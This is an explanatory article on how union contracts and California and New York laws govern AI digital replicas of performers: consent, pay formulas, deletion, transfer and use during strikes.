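Equity's AI terms appear to bring Britain level with the United States on consent, where the studio contract has required consent for each project since 2023. Equity had set that as its minimum. *AI and the creative industries*, by the law firm Wiggin, reports that after SAG-AFTRA members approved the 2026 studio contract, Equity said it would accept nothing below the "global industry standard". Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, nevertheless called the AI terms the best in the business, according to *Equity secures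 AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026).

Equity had asked for informed consent to be required before anyone used performances to train AI systems, but it told members that the offer contains no explicit protection of this kind, EconoTimes reports, citing *The Guardian*. SAG-AFTRA didn't win a right of consent either. Under its 2026 studio contract, if an outside company pays a producer for the right to train a publicly available AI system on performances, the producer must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the license.

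Equity's public summary doesn't give the detailed terms on replicas, so it's unclear whether British producers will have to describe the intended use as specifically as American producers do, or give 48 hours' notice before a scan.

Almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer, and the union recommended that they accept it. The ballot closed at noon on November 30, but the result does not appear to have been published by December 5. If members approved the agreement, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. In June, Equity members approved a separate agreement for productions made for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. That agreement requires prior informed consent to recreate or reuse a performance digitally.

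### When refusing may cost the job

All these rules depend on performers being able to refuse, but many can't risk losing the work. An actor who learns two days before filming that the production wants to scan her may suspect that she will lose the part if she refuses, and the notice rule does nothing to prevent that. Actors hired at the last minute are even worse off, because the request for a scan can come with the job offer.

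An actor who alone refuses terms like those in the Galaxy casting may also achieve little, because the publisher can offer them to someone else. Equity warned that performers and agents who accept such terms, with no scope for negotiation, weaken the whole industry's resistance to AI. But anyone who refuses them gives up a fee for the benefit of everyone else.

In its bulletin on the studio terms, SAG-AFTRA responds mostly by pointing to procedural rules. A producer can't simply order a scan on set or rely on consent hidden in the fine print, and must ask permission again for each new project. These rules protect performers well against surprise and concealment, but they do much less for an actor who has read the clause, dislikes it, and signs because she needs the money.

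The game contract's ban is a better answer because it stops the employer from making the request when the performer is under the most pressure. If she later refuses to appear as a replica in another game, she still keeps the job she was hired for. The franchise exception weakens this protection, and the commercials contract does not provide it for advertisements within the same product line.

The business-reason rule for scans could also have helped if it had required producers to give their reason when asking for a scan. The actor could then discuss, for example, whether a stunt double could do the fall instead. As the rule stands, she has to raise the matter herself, which she is unlikely to do if she is afraid of losing the part.

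A producer can replace one reluctant actor much more easily than an entire cast, so performers have more leverage if they refuse together. In an Equity ballot that closed in December 2025, 99.6% of voters said they were prepared to refuse scans on set to win AI protections, on a turnout of 75.1%. The vote was only indicative, and IBC notes that members would have needed a further, statutory ballot before they could legally take industrial action.

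Eleven months later, Pact agreed to require performers' consent for each project. The members' threat to refuse scans may have helped, but the American studios had already accepted the same principle, so it is hard to tell how much the ballot contributed. Telling a union that you would refuse a scan is also much easier than refusing one on set, and the members never had to show how many of them would.

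## State laws that void vague replica clauses

An actor who signs a replica clause because she needs the job may later be able to get out of it under section 927 of California's Labor Code or section 5-302 of New York's General Obligations Law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law on September 17, 2024, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *New York Limits AI-Powered Knockoffs of Actor Images and Voices* (2024) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law that December.

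Both laws apply to agreements for "personal or professional services", whether or not the employer has signed a union contract. California's bill borrowed language from the 2023 studio contract but extended its protections to advertisements, games and non-union work, according to TheWrap's *California Senate Passes AI Protection Bill Endorsed by SAG-AFTRA*. A person who licenses old recordings without doing new work may fall outside both laws, because that agreement is arguably not for services.

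### Three conditions

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024), a clause is unenforceable only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It allows a company to make a replica and use it in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The person did not have a qualifying lawyer or union.

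New York's law has the same three conditions, with an important difference in how it words the third.

As enacted, California's 2024 law voids a replica clause only if the clause lacks a specific description and the performer also lacked representation. Some published summaries make the law sound stronger. SAG-AFTRA told members that a clause needs both, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026) described the law as defeating clauses that lack either one. Under that reading, an actor without a lawyer could escape even a detailed clause. Lopez, Kelley and Mantrala, in *New York's Digital Replica Law and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, read New York's law as also requiring every condition for voiding a contract to be met, so a contract that meets only one or two remains enforceable.

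An employer can therefore protect itself by writing a specific clause or by dealing with a represented performer. It doesn't have to do both.

### Work the person would have done

It is unclear how courts would apply the first condition when a replica does something the performer can't. *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* (Glukhov, 2024) gives the example of a replica that turns a mediocre guitarist into a virtuoso. The company could argue that the performer would never have played the guitar solo, so the replica didn't replace any of her work. She could answer that she would have acted in the scene while a professional recorded the music.

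The same dispute could arise over a dangerous stunt or a speech in a language the actor doesn't know. If courts accepted the company's argument, performers would have the least protection against replicas that differ most from anything they have done.

### The missing description

Neither law defines a "reasonably specific" description. Under both, a clause without one remains enforceable if the uses are consistent with the terms of the person's contract and with the "fundamental character of the photography or soundtrack as recorded or performed".

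For example, a company could probably use an actor's replica to correct a patient's name that she mispronounced in a hospital drama. The correction fits both the job she accepted and the scene she recorded. The company would have more trouble if it generated a scene in which her kindly nurse poisons the patient. She agreed to play the nurse, but the new scene changes the character of what she performed.

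If a contract permits every imaginable use, almost any use is consistent with its terms. The performer then has to rely on the second half of the exception, the character of the recorded work. Glukhov notes that courts will have to decide how much that protects her.

### What counts as having a lawyer

In California, the performer's lawyer must have negotiated the license of the replica rights, and the commercial terms must appear clearly and conspicuously in a document that the performer signed or initialed. A lawyer who negotiated only the performer's fee doesn't qualify, and neither does an agent who isn't a lawyer.

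Glukhov asks what happens if a lawyer negotiates an addendum on replicas but the performer negotiated the main contract alone. It is also unclear whether a lawyer has "negotiated" a contract if the studio refuses to change a word. A performer probably can't make a vague clause enforceable by waiving her right to counsel, according to *Lights, Camera, Legislation* (Miller, Trowell and Vallens, 2025), but no court has settled that question either.

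In written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) about a federal bill with a similar rule, SAG-AFTRA argued that representation matters because licensing one's digital identity is unlike any other transfer of property, and people need protection when the other side has far more leverage. A lawyer can explain what "in perpetuity" means but can't give an unknown actor much more leverage. Under these laws, the lawyer's involvement also makes a vague clause enforceable.

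New York's version of this condition contains an extra "not". In the text published by the New York State Senate, the condition applies when no lawyer negotiated the replica rights for the person "and the licensing terms are not stated clearly and conspicuously".

If the second "not" is a drafting slip, the rule is the same as California's, and a lawyer counts only if the terms are also clear. On another reading, a performer must show both that she had no such lawyer and that the terms were unclear. An employer could then keep a vague clause enforceable by printing it in bold and getting a separate signature, even if the performer had no lawyer.

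The bill's history supports the first reading. The original version in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7676B* (2023) called for a lawyer and a standalone written agreement, and it had no second "not". The word appeared when legislators replaced the standalone agreement with a requirement for clear terms. California legislators considered nearly identical wording in April 2024, also without the extra "not". An employer could still argue that a court should apply the words New York enacted.

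### The union exception

The third condition is also not met if a union represents workers who do the proposed work and its collective agreement expressly addresses the use of replicas. The agreement's standard then replaces the statute's.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, had called California's bill "an effort to legislate a subject of collective bargaining", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024). The exception largely addresses that complaint because it lets studios and unions make their own rules, but neither law sets a minimum for those rules. The studio, game and commercials contracts cover replicas in detail and should qualify easily. A weaker union's contract might qualify with one permissive sentence, which would leave its members worse off than performers with no union.

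Glukhov writes that union membership rules out the statute's protection and leaves the unions to police replicas, but the statute's test is whether a union represents the performer, not whether she is a member. A non-member hired for a union film is represented through the contract that covers the job. A SAG-AFTRA member who breaks union rules by working for a company that hasn't signed a union contract has a reasonable argument that section 927 still protects her, because no collective agreement covers that job.

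Advertisers may be able to use one consent form for both union and non-union performers. According to Davis+Gilbert, complying with the commercials contract also satisfies current state laws, so a company can base the form on the union's rider.

### How legislators narrowed the bills

New York's bill dates from October 2, 2023, during the film and television actors' strike, and California's dates from the following February. In their original forms, both bills also covered clauses that let a company train generative AI on a person's voice and likeness, and they required a clause to "clearly define and detail" all the proposed uses.

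Legislators removed AI training from both bills, so a company can still obtain broad rights to train a model on an actor's work. The laws help the actor only if someone uses the model to generate a performance in place of the actor's own.

The standard for descriptions also changed when the Assembly committee agreed to the Motion Picture Association's request that California use the studio contract's phrase, "reasonably specific description". The exception for consistent uses was absent from the committee's April amendments but present in the June version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024) analyzed. New York legislators also added it in the last version of their bill.

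These changes made the laws weaker but probably easier to pass. The California Senate committee had received no timely opposition by July, and the Assembly had already approved the bill 62 to 0. Knight's *Digital Replica Licensing Bill Passes New York State* reports that both houses passed New York's bill unanimously.

### Which contracts are covered

California's original bill would have applied retroactively and required companies to notify affected performers in writing by February 1, 2025. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected to the retroactive effect, and legislators dropped both provisions.

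The final law covers new performances "fixed" on or after January 1, 2025, whatever the date of the contract. In New York, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general obligations law* (2023) applies only to contracts made or modified on or after that date.

| Contract | Replica performance | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2022, never modified | Fixed in 2024 | Not covered | Not covered |
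| Signed in 2022, never modified | Fixed in 2026 | Covered | Not covered |
| Signed in 2022, modified in 2025 | Fixed in 2026 | Covered | Covered |
| Signed in 2026 | Fixed in 2026 | Covered | Covered |

California's rule is more useful to performers who signed broad clauses before they had any reason to think about AI. It is also open to a constitutional challenge, because the US and California constitutions prohibit laws that substantially impair contracts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the bill probably doesn't, because it affects only vague clauses that performers signed without representation, and the parties to many of them wouldn't have expected a generic phrase about a "simulated" likeness to make the performer obsolete. A company could reply that it had explicitly bargained for future technologies. Even then, the committee expected the law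 to survive, since courts uphold nearly all laws that serve a legitimate public purpose by reasonable means.

Section 927 may not cover live replicas because it uses the word "fixed". The section doesn't define the word, but in copyright law it generally means recorded in some lasting form. If a game character speaks a line live and nobody records it, the company could argue that the performance was never fixed, so the law doesn't apply. The actor could respond that California's definition of a replica includes one in a "transmission". New York's law doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the word "fixed".

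### One clause, three actors

While the California bill was before the Assembly, the office of its author, Assembly member Kalra, gave an example of a clause the bill would void. In the clause, a "Player" consents to the use of their name, biography, and "actual or simulated" voice and likeness for no additional pay. The company may use them in all media and by any technology "now known or hereafter developed, throughout the universe and in perpetuity".

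Clauses like this are common. The committee's 2026 analysis quotes the law professor Jennifer Rothman, who writes that aspiring actors, musicians and models routinely sign blanket licenses, some of them perpetual, to get an agent or a role.

An actor signs a contract containing the clause in 2026 to play a detective's sister in a California thriller. The producer later uses her replica to repair a muffled line and then to play the lead in a sequel, without asking or paying her.

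The clause doesn't mention replacing her work, and the reference to her biography suggests that its purpose was publicity. That reading doesn't help the producer much, because a clause that covers only publicity doesn't permit the sequel. If the clause does cover new performances by a "simulated" actor, it meets the first condition. It also meets the second, since "all media" doesn't describe an intended use.

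*A non-union actor with no lawyer* also meets the third condition. The producer can probably still repair the muffled line under the exception for consistent uses, but it can't enforce the clause for the sequel, which is new work and doesn't preserve the character of anything she recorded.

An actor with a lawyer could be worse off than one without. If the lawyer negotiated the replica rights, and the terms appear in bold above her initials, the third condition fails. Section 927 then does not void the clause, even though it is just as vague and pays her nothing for the sequel. The argument for this result is that a competent lawyer would have removed the clause or charged a high price for it. If the lawyer discussed only her fee for the thriller, she can still use the statute.

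A union member working under the studio contract can't rely on section 927, because her union's agreement expressly addresses replicas. But that agreement requires her consent for the sequel, so she can object through the union instead.

### What the laws leave alone

A performer whose replica clause is void must still honor the rest of the contract, including any duty to promote the film or return for reshoots.

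California's law also preserves exclusivity grants "contained in, or related to" the replica clause. An actor who gave a studio exclusive rights to her replica might be able to stop the studio from generating a new performance but still face a claim if she licensed her voice to a competitor. New York's law protects the rest of the contract but doesn't mention exclusivity.

Neither law sets a price for replica work or limits how long a license can last. In its answers about the federal bill, SAG-AFTRA said it was open to time limits and to requiring separate consent for each project, but neither state adopted those ideas.

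The laws also impose no duty about what a replica says. An employer could describe a use as "answering customers' questions about our phones in live conversation", which may well be specific enough. If the replica then insulted a customer, neither section would require the employer to correct it.

Performers may also struggle to use the protection they have. Glukhov expects abuses to go unchecked when the person replicated can't afford to bring a claim.

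### Rulings and amendments through 2026

As of December 5, 2026, no court appears to have interpreted either section. The closest decision came in July 2025, when a court let two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, proceed with some of their claims against the AI voice company Lovo under other New York laws. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the court accepted that Lovo's model was arguably replicating their voices again each time it generated a clip. A performer in California could use that reasoning to argue that every clip is a "new performance", even if the company built the model before 2025.

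Legislators don't appear to have amended either section. California passed another law on digital replicas, SB 1111, in 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it along with other bills. Newsom signed it on September 30, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), but it changes the Civil and Penal Codes, not section 927.

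## How replica work is paid

Performers normally earn by the day or the session, so replica work has no obvious rate. Under the union contracts, a producer may pay by the number of days the performer would have worked, by the amount of material the replica generates, or with a flat fee for unlimited use. Only the first two payments increase with the size of the job.

### Paying for days not worked

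Since 2023, pay for employment-based replicas under the studio contract has been based on days of work. If a studio generates new scenes for the film an actor was hired for, it estimates how many days she would have needed to perform them in person and pays her for those days. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) lists the minimum for a day performer as $1,283 a day until June 30, 2027, rising to $1,402 in the contract's last year. At the $1,283 rate, the studio would owe her at least $2,566 for a fall from a roof that would have taken two days to film.

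This method is weak because the producer makes the estimate and saves money by guessing low. The game contract prices visual replicas the same way, and the employers' May 2025 offer, which SAG-AFTRA published, required a good-faith estimate using "objective criteria". The estimate leaves out overtime, missed meal breaks and idle days between shooting days, all of which can add to a human performer's pay.

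Independently created replicas had no minimum price in films and television until this year. A studio needed the performer's consent and had to contribute to the union's benefit funds, but it could agree on any fee with the performer. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 contract makes the day performer's rate the minimum. It also requires residuals whenever a human giving the same performance would have earned them.

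A star would not have accepted $1,283, so the new minimum mainly helps actors with little bargaining power. For them, the residuals could be worth more than the day's pay if the film keeps selling. It is unclear whether the minimum rises with the size of the role. A studio might use a replica in a lead role that would have kept a human actor on set for 30 days. At the day rate, 30 days would pay $38,490, but the studio might argue that a single payment of $1,283 satisfies the rule, which would leave the actor's right to refuse as her best protection.

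### Advertisements

According to SAG-AFTRA, the commercials contract requires a producer to pay at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which the replica performs. The producer also owes the usual use fees, which cover showing the commercial over a set period, and holding fees, which preserve the right to keep using it. Any time the performer spends helping to create the replica counts as work time.

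The current session fee for an actor on camera is $855.20, according to *SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Payment Structure*, so the minimum for a replica, which is 50% higher, is $1,282.80. Use fees make up most of the bill, which weakens the premium as a reason to hire the actor in person. XR Extreme Reach's *SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Session and Use Summary* (2026) lists $3,712.80 for a year's use on websites and social media, and a year on streaming platforms costs $10,000.

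| One commercial, shown for a year | Actor in person | Replica | Extra cost of the replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and social media | $4,568.00 | $4,995.60 | 9% |
| Streaming platforms | $10,855.20 | $11,282.80 | 4% |

These totals exclude holding fees and assume that the producer pays the session and use fees in full. For an extra $427.60, the producer avoids bringing the actor to a set, which could easily save more than that on crew alone. The contract's rules on travel and rest periods also do not apply.

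The producer doesn't owe the 1.5 session fees if the performer's session pay already covered the work, for instance because she could have done it during a paid session. If an actor finishes filming three hours early and the producer later generates one more slogan, the producer can argue that she had time to record it that day. The producer must still pay use and holding fees for the commercial.

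The contract also bars producers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially" for economic advantage. If a synthetic performer appears alongside at least one human performer covered by the contract, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees into the union's benefit funds, plus use and holding fees at scale where they apply. If no covered human performer appears on camera, the producer and the union bargain over the amount.

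So the advertisers accepted something close to the "Tilly Tax" a year before the studios rejected it. A synthetic performer in a mixed cast costs roughly as much as a replica, which removes much of the financial reason to prefer the synthetic. But the money supports performers' health and retirement benefits, and the actor who lost the job receives none of it directly.

### Paying by the line in games

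According to Slator, a game developer pays one session fee for every 300 lines a vocal replica generates. A line is ten words on average or a single sound, such as a monster's roar.

Developers appear to owe a full fee for any part of a 300-line block. SAG-AFTRA summarized the rule during the talks as "scale/portion of 300 lines". Law Insider's *Limited Integration* reproduces the equivalent clause from the union's contract for lower-budget games, which sets a session fee "for each 300 lines or portion thereof bought out". Under that wording, a developer would pay one full fee for a single line and two for 301 lines. "Bought out" also implies that the developer pays only once, however long the game stays on sale.

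The last rate in the old contract was $956.75 for a four-hour session with up to three voices, according to SAG-AFTRA. Technology Law lists an increase of 15.17% on ratification and 3% in each of the following two Novembers. The current rate is therefore about:

$956.75 × 1.1517 × 1.03 × 1.03 = $1,169

The first increase alone gives $1,102, the same as in SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table*, which covered companies that signed separate terms during the strike. At $1,169 for a full block, a generated line costs $3.90, or 39 cents a word.

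The formula's 300 lines in four hours works out to 75 lines an hour. A recording session costs less per line than a replica when the actor works faster than that, as she might with simple lines, but more when a difficult scene needs many takes. The formula therefore protects actors least in slow, demanding work, although a replica is also most likely to disappoint there.

The employers' offer left unclear whether rejected takes counted toward payment. A developer owed payment only if it used the replica in a released game, but the calculation referred to lines "generated". A developer that generated five versions of a line and kept one would presumably count one, while the performer could argue for five.

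Several smaller rules complete the scheme in that offer:

- A developer that uses a replica only for temporary material before release pays one session fee for the whole game.
- If it generates both voice and image, it owes the higher of the two minimums.
- Generated work counts toward a bonus that grows with the number of sessions. Technology Law puts the bonus at $285 for each of the seventh to tenth sessions.

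Movement during ordinary play falls outside the definition of a visual replica, but a performer may receive a "secondary performance payment" if the developer reuses her movements in another game. Under the offer, the payment was 125% of scale for each session in which she recorded the material, or 135% if the developer decides to pay later. The union wanted the payment to help keep AI from fully displacing movement performers, but the developer pays only once and can then use the material permanently.

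Pay for an independently created replica is mostly negotiable. The performer must also bargain for contributions to her health and retirement plans, which are automatic for other replica work.

Some companies had accepted better terms during the strike. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement*, a company that prompted an AI system with a performer's name, or with the name of a character uniquely associated with her, had to pay at least scale. The union gave up that minimum in the main negotiations. A game developer that copies a film actor's voice may therefore owe her no minimum fee, while a studio that copies the same voice owes her at least a day's pay.

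### A flat fee for live conversation

The game contract requires at least 7.5 times scale for real-time generation, according to GamesBeat. That is about $8,770 at the current session rate, plus 17.5% in benefit contributions from the employer. The employers' offer also gave the performer the maximum session bonus. Davis+Gilbert says the real-time minimum also applies to independently created replicas.

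The developer pays this fee once per game. By May 2025 the union had "conceded on being paid annually", according to its comparison of the two sides' proposals. The union also wanted the live rate to expire with the contract, so that employers would have to renegotiate it once everyone knew more about the technology. A week later, the employers made an offer that left out this expiry date.

At the per-line price, 7.5 session fees would buy:

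7.5 × 300 lines = 2,250 lines

2,250 lines × 10 words = 22,500 words

22,500 words ÷ 150 words per minute = 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours of speech

One player could take days to hear that much from a minor character, but a popular game has many players at once. The table assumes that the character speaks for a third of each conversation.

| Players talking to the character at once | Time to generate 2.5 hours of speech |
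|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 hours |
| 100 | 4.5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.7 seconds |

After that point, the performer earns less than she would have at the per-line price, and the gap grows as long as people keep playing.

This comparison doesn't prove that $8,770 is too little. On the same assumptions, an hour's conversation with one player contains 300 lines, which would cost $1,169 at the per-line price. No developer could sell a game on those terms. A live line also usually reaches only one player or a small group, whereas a developer pays $3.90 for a scripted line that millions may hear. If the comparison counted how many times people heard the voice, the flat fee could look generous for a game with few players.

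The calculation shows that the fee does not depend on the game's success. A royalty could restore that link without making live characters unaffordable. At one cent per hour of conversation, for example, the performer would earn as much as the flat fee after about 877,000 hours, and more if the character stayed popular.

The flat fee could also make improvised speech cheaper than a long script. Suppose a developer wants 12,000 generated lines for a companion character. Generating them before release would cost 40 session fees, or $46,760, while letting the character improvise would cost a minimum of $8,770. A developer might add one improvised conversation to the scripted version and claim that the flat fee covers everything, since the employers' offer called for payment "in one of the following ways". The union would surely dispute that reading, but the offer did not expressly rule it out.

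The union had already objected to another flat fee on similar grounds. The employers had proposed letting developers pay six times scale for unlimited fixed dialogue over three years, with an option to renew. The union pointed out that the deal would be optional for developers, who would pay by the line when they needed less than six sessions' worth of material and offer the flat fee when they needed more. Performers with small parts would never receive the larger sum, while leads who work 40 or 70 sessions on a game would lose most of their pay. The employers apparently withdrew the idea in their May 9 offer.

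They had argued that live speech is difficult to track and pay for by quantity. This argument is stronger for live dialogue than for a fixed script, whose lines a developer can count before release, but software that generates lines can also count them. The interim agreement required a line count with each payment for a vocal replica and set no separate flat fee for live dialogue. Companies signed it, though some may have had no plans for live characters.

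### Do these prices discourage replacement?

Both sides presented the game contract as protection for performers. Audrey Cooling, the producers' spokesperson, told GamesBeat that the contract combined wage increases of more than 24% with "industry-leading" requirements for transparency, consent and compensation. The union told members it had fought as hard as it could, because AI performance was as "seamless and tempting" in games as in any modern medium. During the talks, it had warned that flat fees are usually a deliberate discount for employers.

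Davis+Gilbert, a law firm that advises companies, expects more game producers to turn to AI, particularly independently created replicas, because of the "potential cost savings". Its prediction deserves some weight because its lawyers are explaining the contract to the people who will decide whether to use it.

PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement* suggests that the consent rules may prove ineffective, although famous voice actors might have the leverage to refuse. The same imbalance in leverage affects pay, especially for newcomers when the contract sets no minimum and leaves the price entirely to bargaining.

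None of these predictions is based on a count of replicas used or jobs lost. Judging by the pay formulas, the effect probably depends on the size and kind of job. Replacing an actor for a few lines in a game makes little financial sense, because the developer owes a full session fee either way. The same is true of a single day on a film, unless the scene is dangerous or the actor is unavailable. In both cases, a replica saves nothing on wages but can still reduce studio, travel and scheduling costs.

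For long game scripts, the per-line price keeps the performer's pay roughly in proportion to the work, but her replica may do all of it. She then can't shape the character in the recording booth, and the director and sound engineer may lose their jobs on the session.

Live dialogue is harder to judge because no actor could hold thousands of conversations at once, which makes much of what the developer buys new. The flat fee of $8,770 may be welcome to a performer who would otherwise have recorded a dozen stock phrases. But if the live character replaces a large scripted part, the developer pays much less than it would to hire the actor or generate a fixed script.

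None of these fees depend on what the replica says. At the per-line price, a word costs 39 cents whether the replica is reading a weather report or using a racial slur. An actor with enough leverage can ask for more if a role involves offensive material, but for live dialogue she has to set her price before anyone knows what players will ask. If she then loses other work because of something the replica says, the pay clauses don't require the developer to pay her more.

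## Limits on keeping, transferring and reusing a replica

A producer that has paid to use a replica still has a computer file that can generate more performances. It could keep the file for years, sell it, or use it while the performer is on strike. The union contracts restrict all three, but some contracts are much stricter than others.

### Access and security

Under the 2026 studio contract, a producer may give access to a replica only to people with a legitimate business need, according to the Association of Talent Agents. The producer must also make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access, use or copying. Advertisers accepted nearly identical wording in the 2025 commercials contract.

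An editor finishing an actor's scenes clearly has a business need to use the replica, but an executive who wants the actor's voice for a birthday message does not. The duty to protect the file is harder to apply because it depends on the producer's effort. If the producer had sensible defenses and a thief still copied the replica, the producer may have met the contract's requirements even though the performer can't get the copy back.

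Under a separate rule in the studio contract, producers may not use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for anything unrelated to the film, except security equipment such as fingerprint door locks.

The employers' May 2025 offer for games had no security clause for replicas, so game performers may have to rely on privacy law. In a bulletin about AI in games, SAG-AFTRA told members that a replica would count as personally identifiable information in many states.

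### Deletion and reuse in advertising

The commercials contract, as published by SAG-AFTRA, lets a producer keep a replica for as long as it may use the commercial made with that replica, normally 24 months. If the producer never makes such a commercial, it can keep the replica for 24 months after the performer agreed to its creation. In either case, it must then delete every copy and certify the deletion to the performer in writing within 90 days, unless the performer has agreed in writing to a longer period.

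New commercials made with the replica can extend the time a producer may keep it. They normally get the same period of use as the original, but never less than six months. A producer that starts a new commercial in the 24th month, the last month allowed, could therefore keep the replica for at least 30 months.

The producer can reuse the replica only as the performer agreed. The contract gives the example of an actor who agrees to let her replica float through the air to show how light a yogurt is. The producer can later put her on a magic carpet, because that also conveys floating. The producer needs new consent to show her meditating on a mountain, use her voice without her image, or change her accent or eye color.

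The deletion rule has a weakness because it defines a replica as a computer program that can generate new performances. The producer must delete the program but can keep the finished commercials, and a few seconds of speech from one of them may be enough to build another voice replica. The producer would need the performer's consent to build it. Deleting the program therefore makes casual reuse less likely, but it can't make reuse impossible.

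### Replica Studios' one-year experiment

SAG-AFTRA tried a stricter time limit in its January 2024 agreement with Replica Studios. The company could hire union members, copy their voices and license the copies to game developers. The trade publication Game Developer reported that the agreement was an "experimental" one-year deal that required the company to delete a voice replica once the project or contract ended.

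The union released the full terms after members objected to the deal, according to GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members*. The agreement covered only "linear scripted content" in video games. A developer could generate a guard's prewritten warning, but the union would have had to negotiate separately over a guard whose warnings were made up by AI. The agreement also excluded animated films and television.

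These limits suited Replica because its business was supplying voices to others. It had worked with several game studios, including Crytek and Hangar 13, and a voice it licensed repeatedly could have ended up in many games. An expiry date let performers reconsider after seeing how customers used their voices.

The one-year term would have ended around January 2025. No public record appears to show whether the parties renewed it or whether Replica deleted the voices it had copied. The performers may know, but the agreement gives everyone else little evidence that deletion clauses work.

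The union had said that the agreement would inform its talks with the major game companies. By the following summer, those companies had a contract that permits live, unscripted speech for a single fee per game. The employers' last offer included no deletion date either. Their withdrawn proposal for unlimited fixed dialogue had a three-year limit, the closest thing to a deletion date, but it would have let a developer keep using the lines it had already generated.

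SAG-AFTRA got less from the major game companies than from Replica Studios, possibly because Replica needed the union's members to supply its product, while the game companies could withstand a strike of nearly a year.

### Selling a replica

According to the Association of Talent Agents, a studio that sells a replica remains responsible for the contract's replica protections unless the union approves the buyer's financial responsibility and the buyer promises in writing to follow the rules, including the performer's right to take violations to arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and can't unreasonably withhold approval.

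The financial check matters because a studio might otherwise sell its replicas to a shell company with no money, which would promise to pay performers and then close. Under this rule, the studio would still be liable unless the union had approved the shell company.

The rule applies when a producer transfers ownership of the replica. If an investor buys the entire production company, the same company still owns the replica, so the union would probably have no say. The company would keep its duties, but new owners would decide how carefully to honor them.

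Anyone who buys the rights to a commercial signs a transfer form. The 2025 version bars the buyer from using a replica "for any purpose in any field or medium" without following the contract's AI rules. When asking a performer to agree to a new use, the buyer must say whether a union contract will cover the work. The buyer also acknowledges that union rules forbid members to let their replicas be used in non-union productions of a kind SAG-AFTRA's contracts cover.

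If the buyer resells the commercial, it must notify the union within 30 days and provide a copy of a similar agreement with the next owner. The form can therefore bind each later owner to similar promises about the replica. But the notice comes after the resale, too late for the union to object to the new owner. The replica terms added in 2025 also contain no financial check of their own.

### Strikes

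Strikers pressure employers by withholding work, but employers could use replicas to get that work anyway. SAG-AFTRA treated permission to use a replica as one of the services that members withhold in its bulletin on games, so any consent given before a strike would be suspended until the strike ended.

The 2026 studio contract prohibits producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Both conditions leave gaps. A studio can presumably still use a replica to repair a muffled word, since that never requires consent. The old exemption for dubbing still applies to films that began shooting before July 2027, so a studio could use an actor's replica to dub her entire performance into Spanish while she was on strike.

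A strike over the next studio contract would probably begin after the current one ends on June 30, 2030. As in 2023, the union might be unable to take a breach to arbitration during the strike, when the strike rule would be most useful.

The commercials contract suspends consent to create new performances during any strike over that contract. A strike against the film studios would not trigger the rule.

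SAG-AFTRA and video game companies fought for months over the use of replicas during strikes. TheWrap quoted the union's complaint that employers wanted a replica to "continue to work, as you, during a future strike". The employers had also wanted performers to return part of their pay before suspending consent. They dropped that demand in May 2025, according to TheWrap's *Video Game Companies Send ‘Last, Best and Final’ Counteroffer to SAG-AFTRA*.

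The employers' offer instead let a developer finish generating material it had already paid for. It was unclear from the wording whether this applied to games under strike or only to other games. If it covered games under strike, a developer could have prepared for a strike by paying for lines early. At the current rate, 3,000 lines would cost about $11,690.

The ratified contract allows performers to suspend consent for generating new material during a strike, as the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported. Slator, describing the union's summary, says consent lapses automatically when the union launches a strike. The employers' offer had included both mechanisms, with consent lapsing automatically for games under strike and performers able to suspend it for other games by written notice.

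The one major exception is that a performer can't revoke her consent because of a strike once a developer has built her replica into a game for real-time generation, according to Slator. The final contract is consistent with the union's summary, according to Technology Law.

| | New material during a strike | Replica already speaking live |
|---|---|---|
| Studio contract | Prohibited if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work | Same rule |
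| Game contract | Consent suspended | Replica keeps running |
| Commercials contract | Consent suspended if the strike is over this contract | No exception for live use |

### Withdrawing consent from a live game

The employers have a reasonable case for the exception. People who bought a game with a talking companion expect the character to keep talking, and the developer has already paid at least 7.5 times scale for the voice. Recorded dialogue also stays in a game during a strike, and nobody expects the developer to recall copies.

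The actor finished her recorded dialogue before the strike, but a live replica produces new dialogue throughout it. If the game is popular, the replica could generate more speech in a day than she recorded in her career. For the union, that is very close to a member crossing the picket line and being unable to stop.

Removing the voice is often technically possible. If the replica runs on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off or substitute another voice. The developer may not be able to do this if the replica runs entirely on players' machines. An exception limited to games of that kind would have been easier to defend, but the contract's exception, as Slator describes it, does not distinguish between the two cases.

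The exception could also cover more than the game that existed when the strike began. The employers' offer protected a replica "incorporated into" a game before consent was suspended. If a developer added a new chapter during the strike and let the companion improvise throughout it, the developer could argue that the replica was already part of the game, and the performer could answer that the chapter is new material. The offer also did not require the game to have been released, so a developer might try to launch a finished game during a strike.

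Before a developer installs a replica for live use, the performer can refuse consent or ask for better terms. Afterward, she can't withdraw her consent, even during a strike. The game contract runs until October 31, 2028, so a developer worried about a strike when it expires has a reason to install live characters before that date.

A strike is the only time these contracts clearly let a performer suspend permission she has validly given. None of them appears to give her a general right to withdraw permission if she changes her mind, for example because she dislikes what the replica has been saying. She can object if the developer goes beyond the agreed description, but on the ground that she never permitted the new use.

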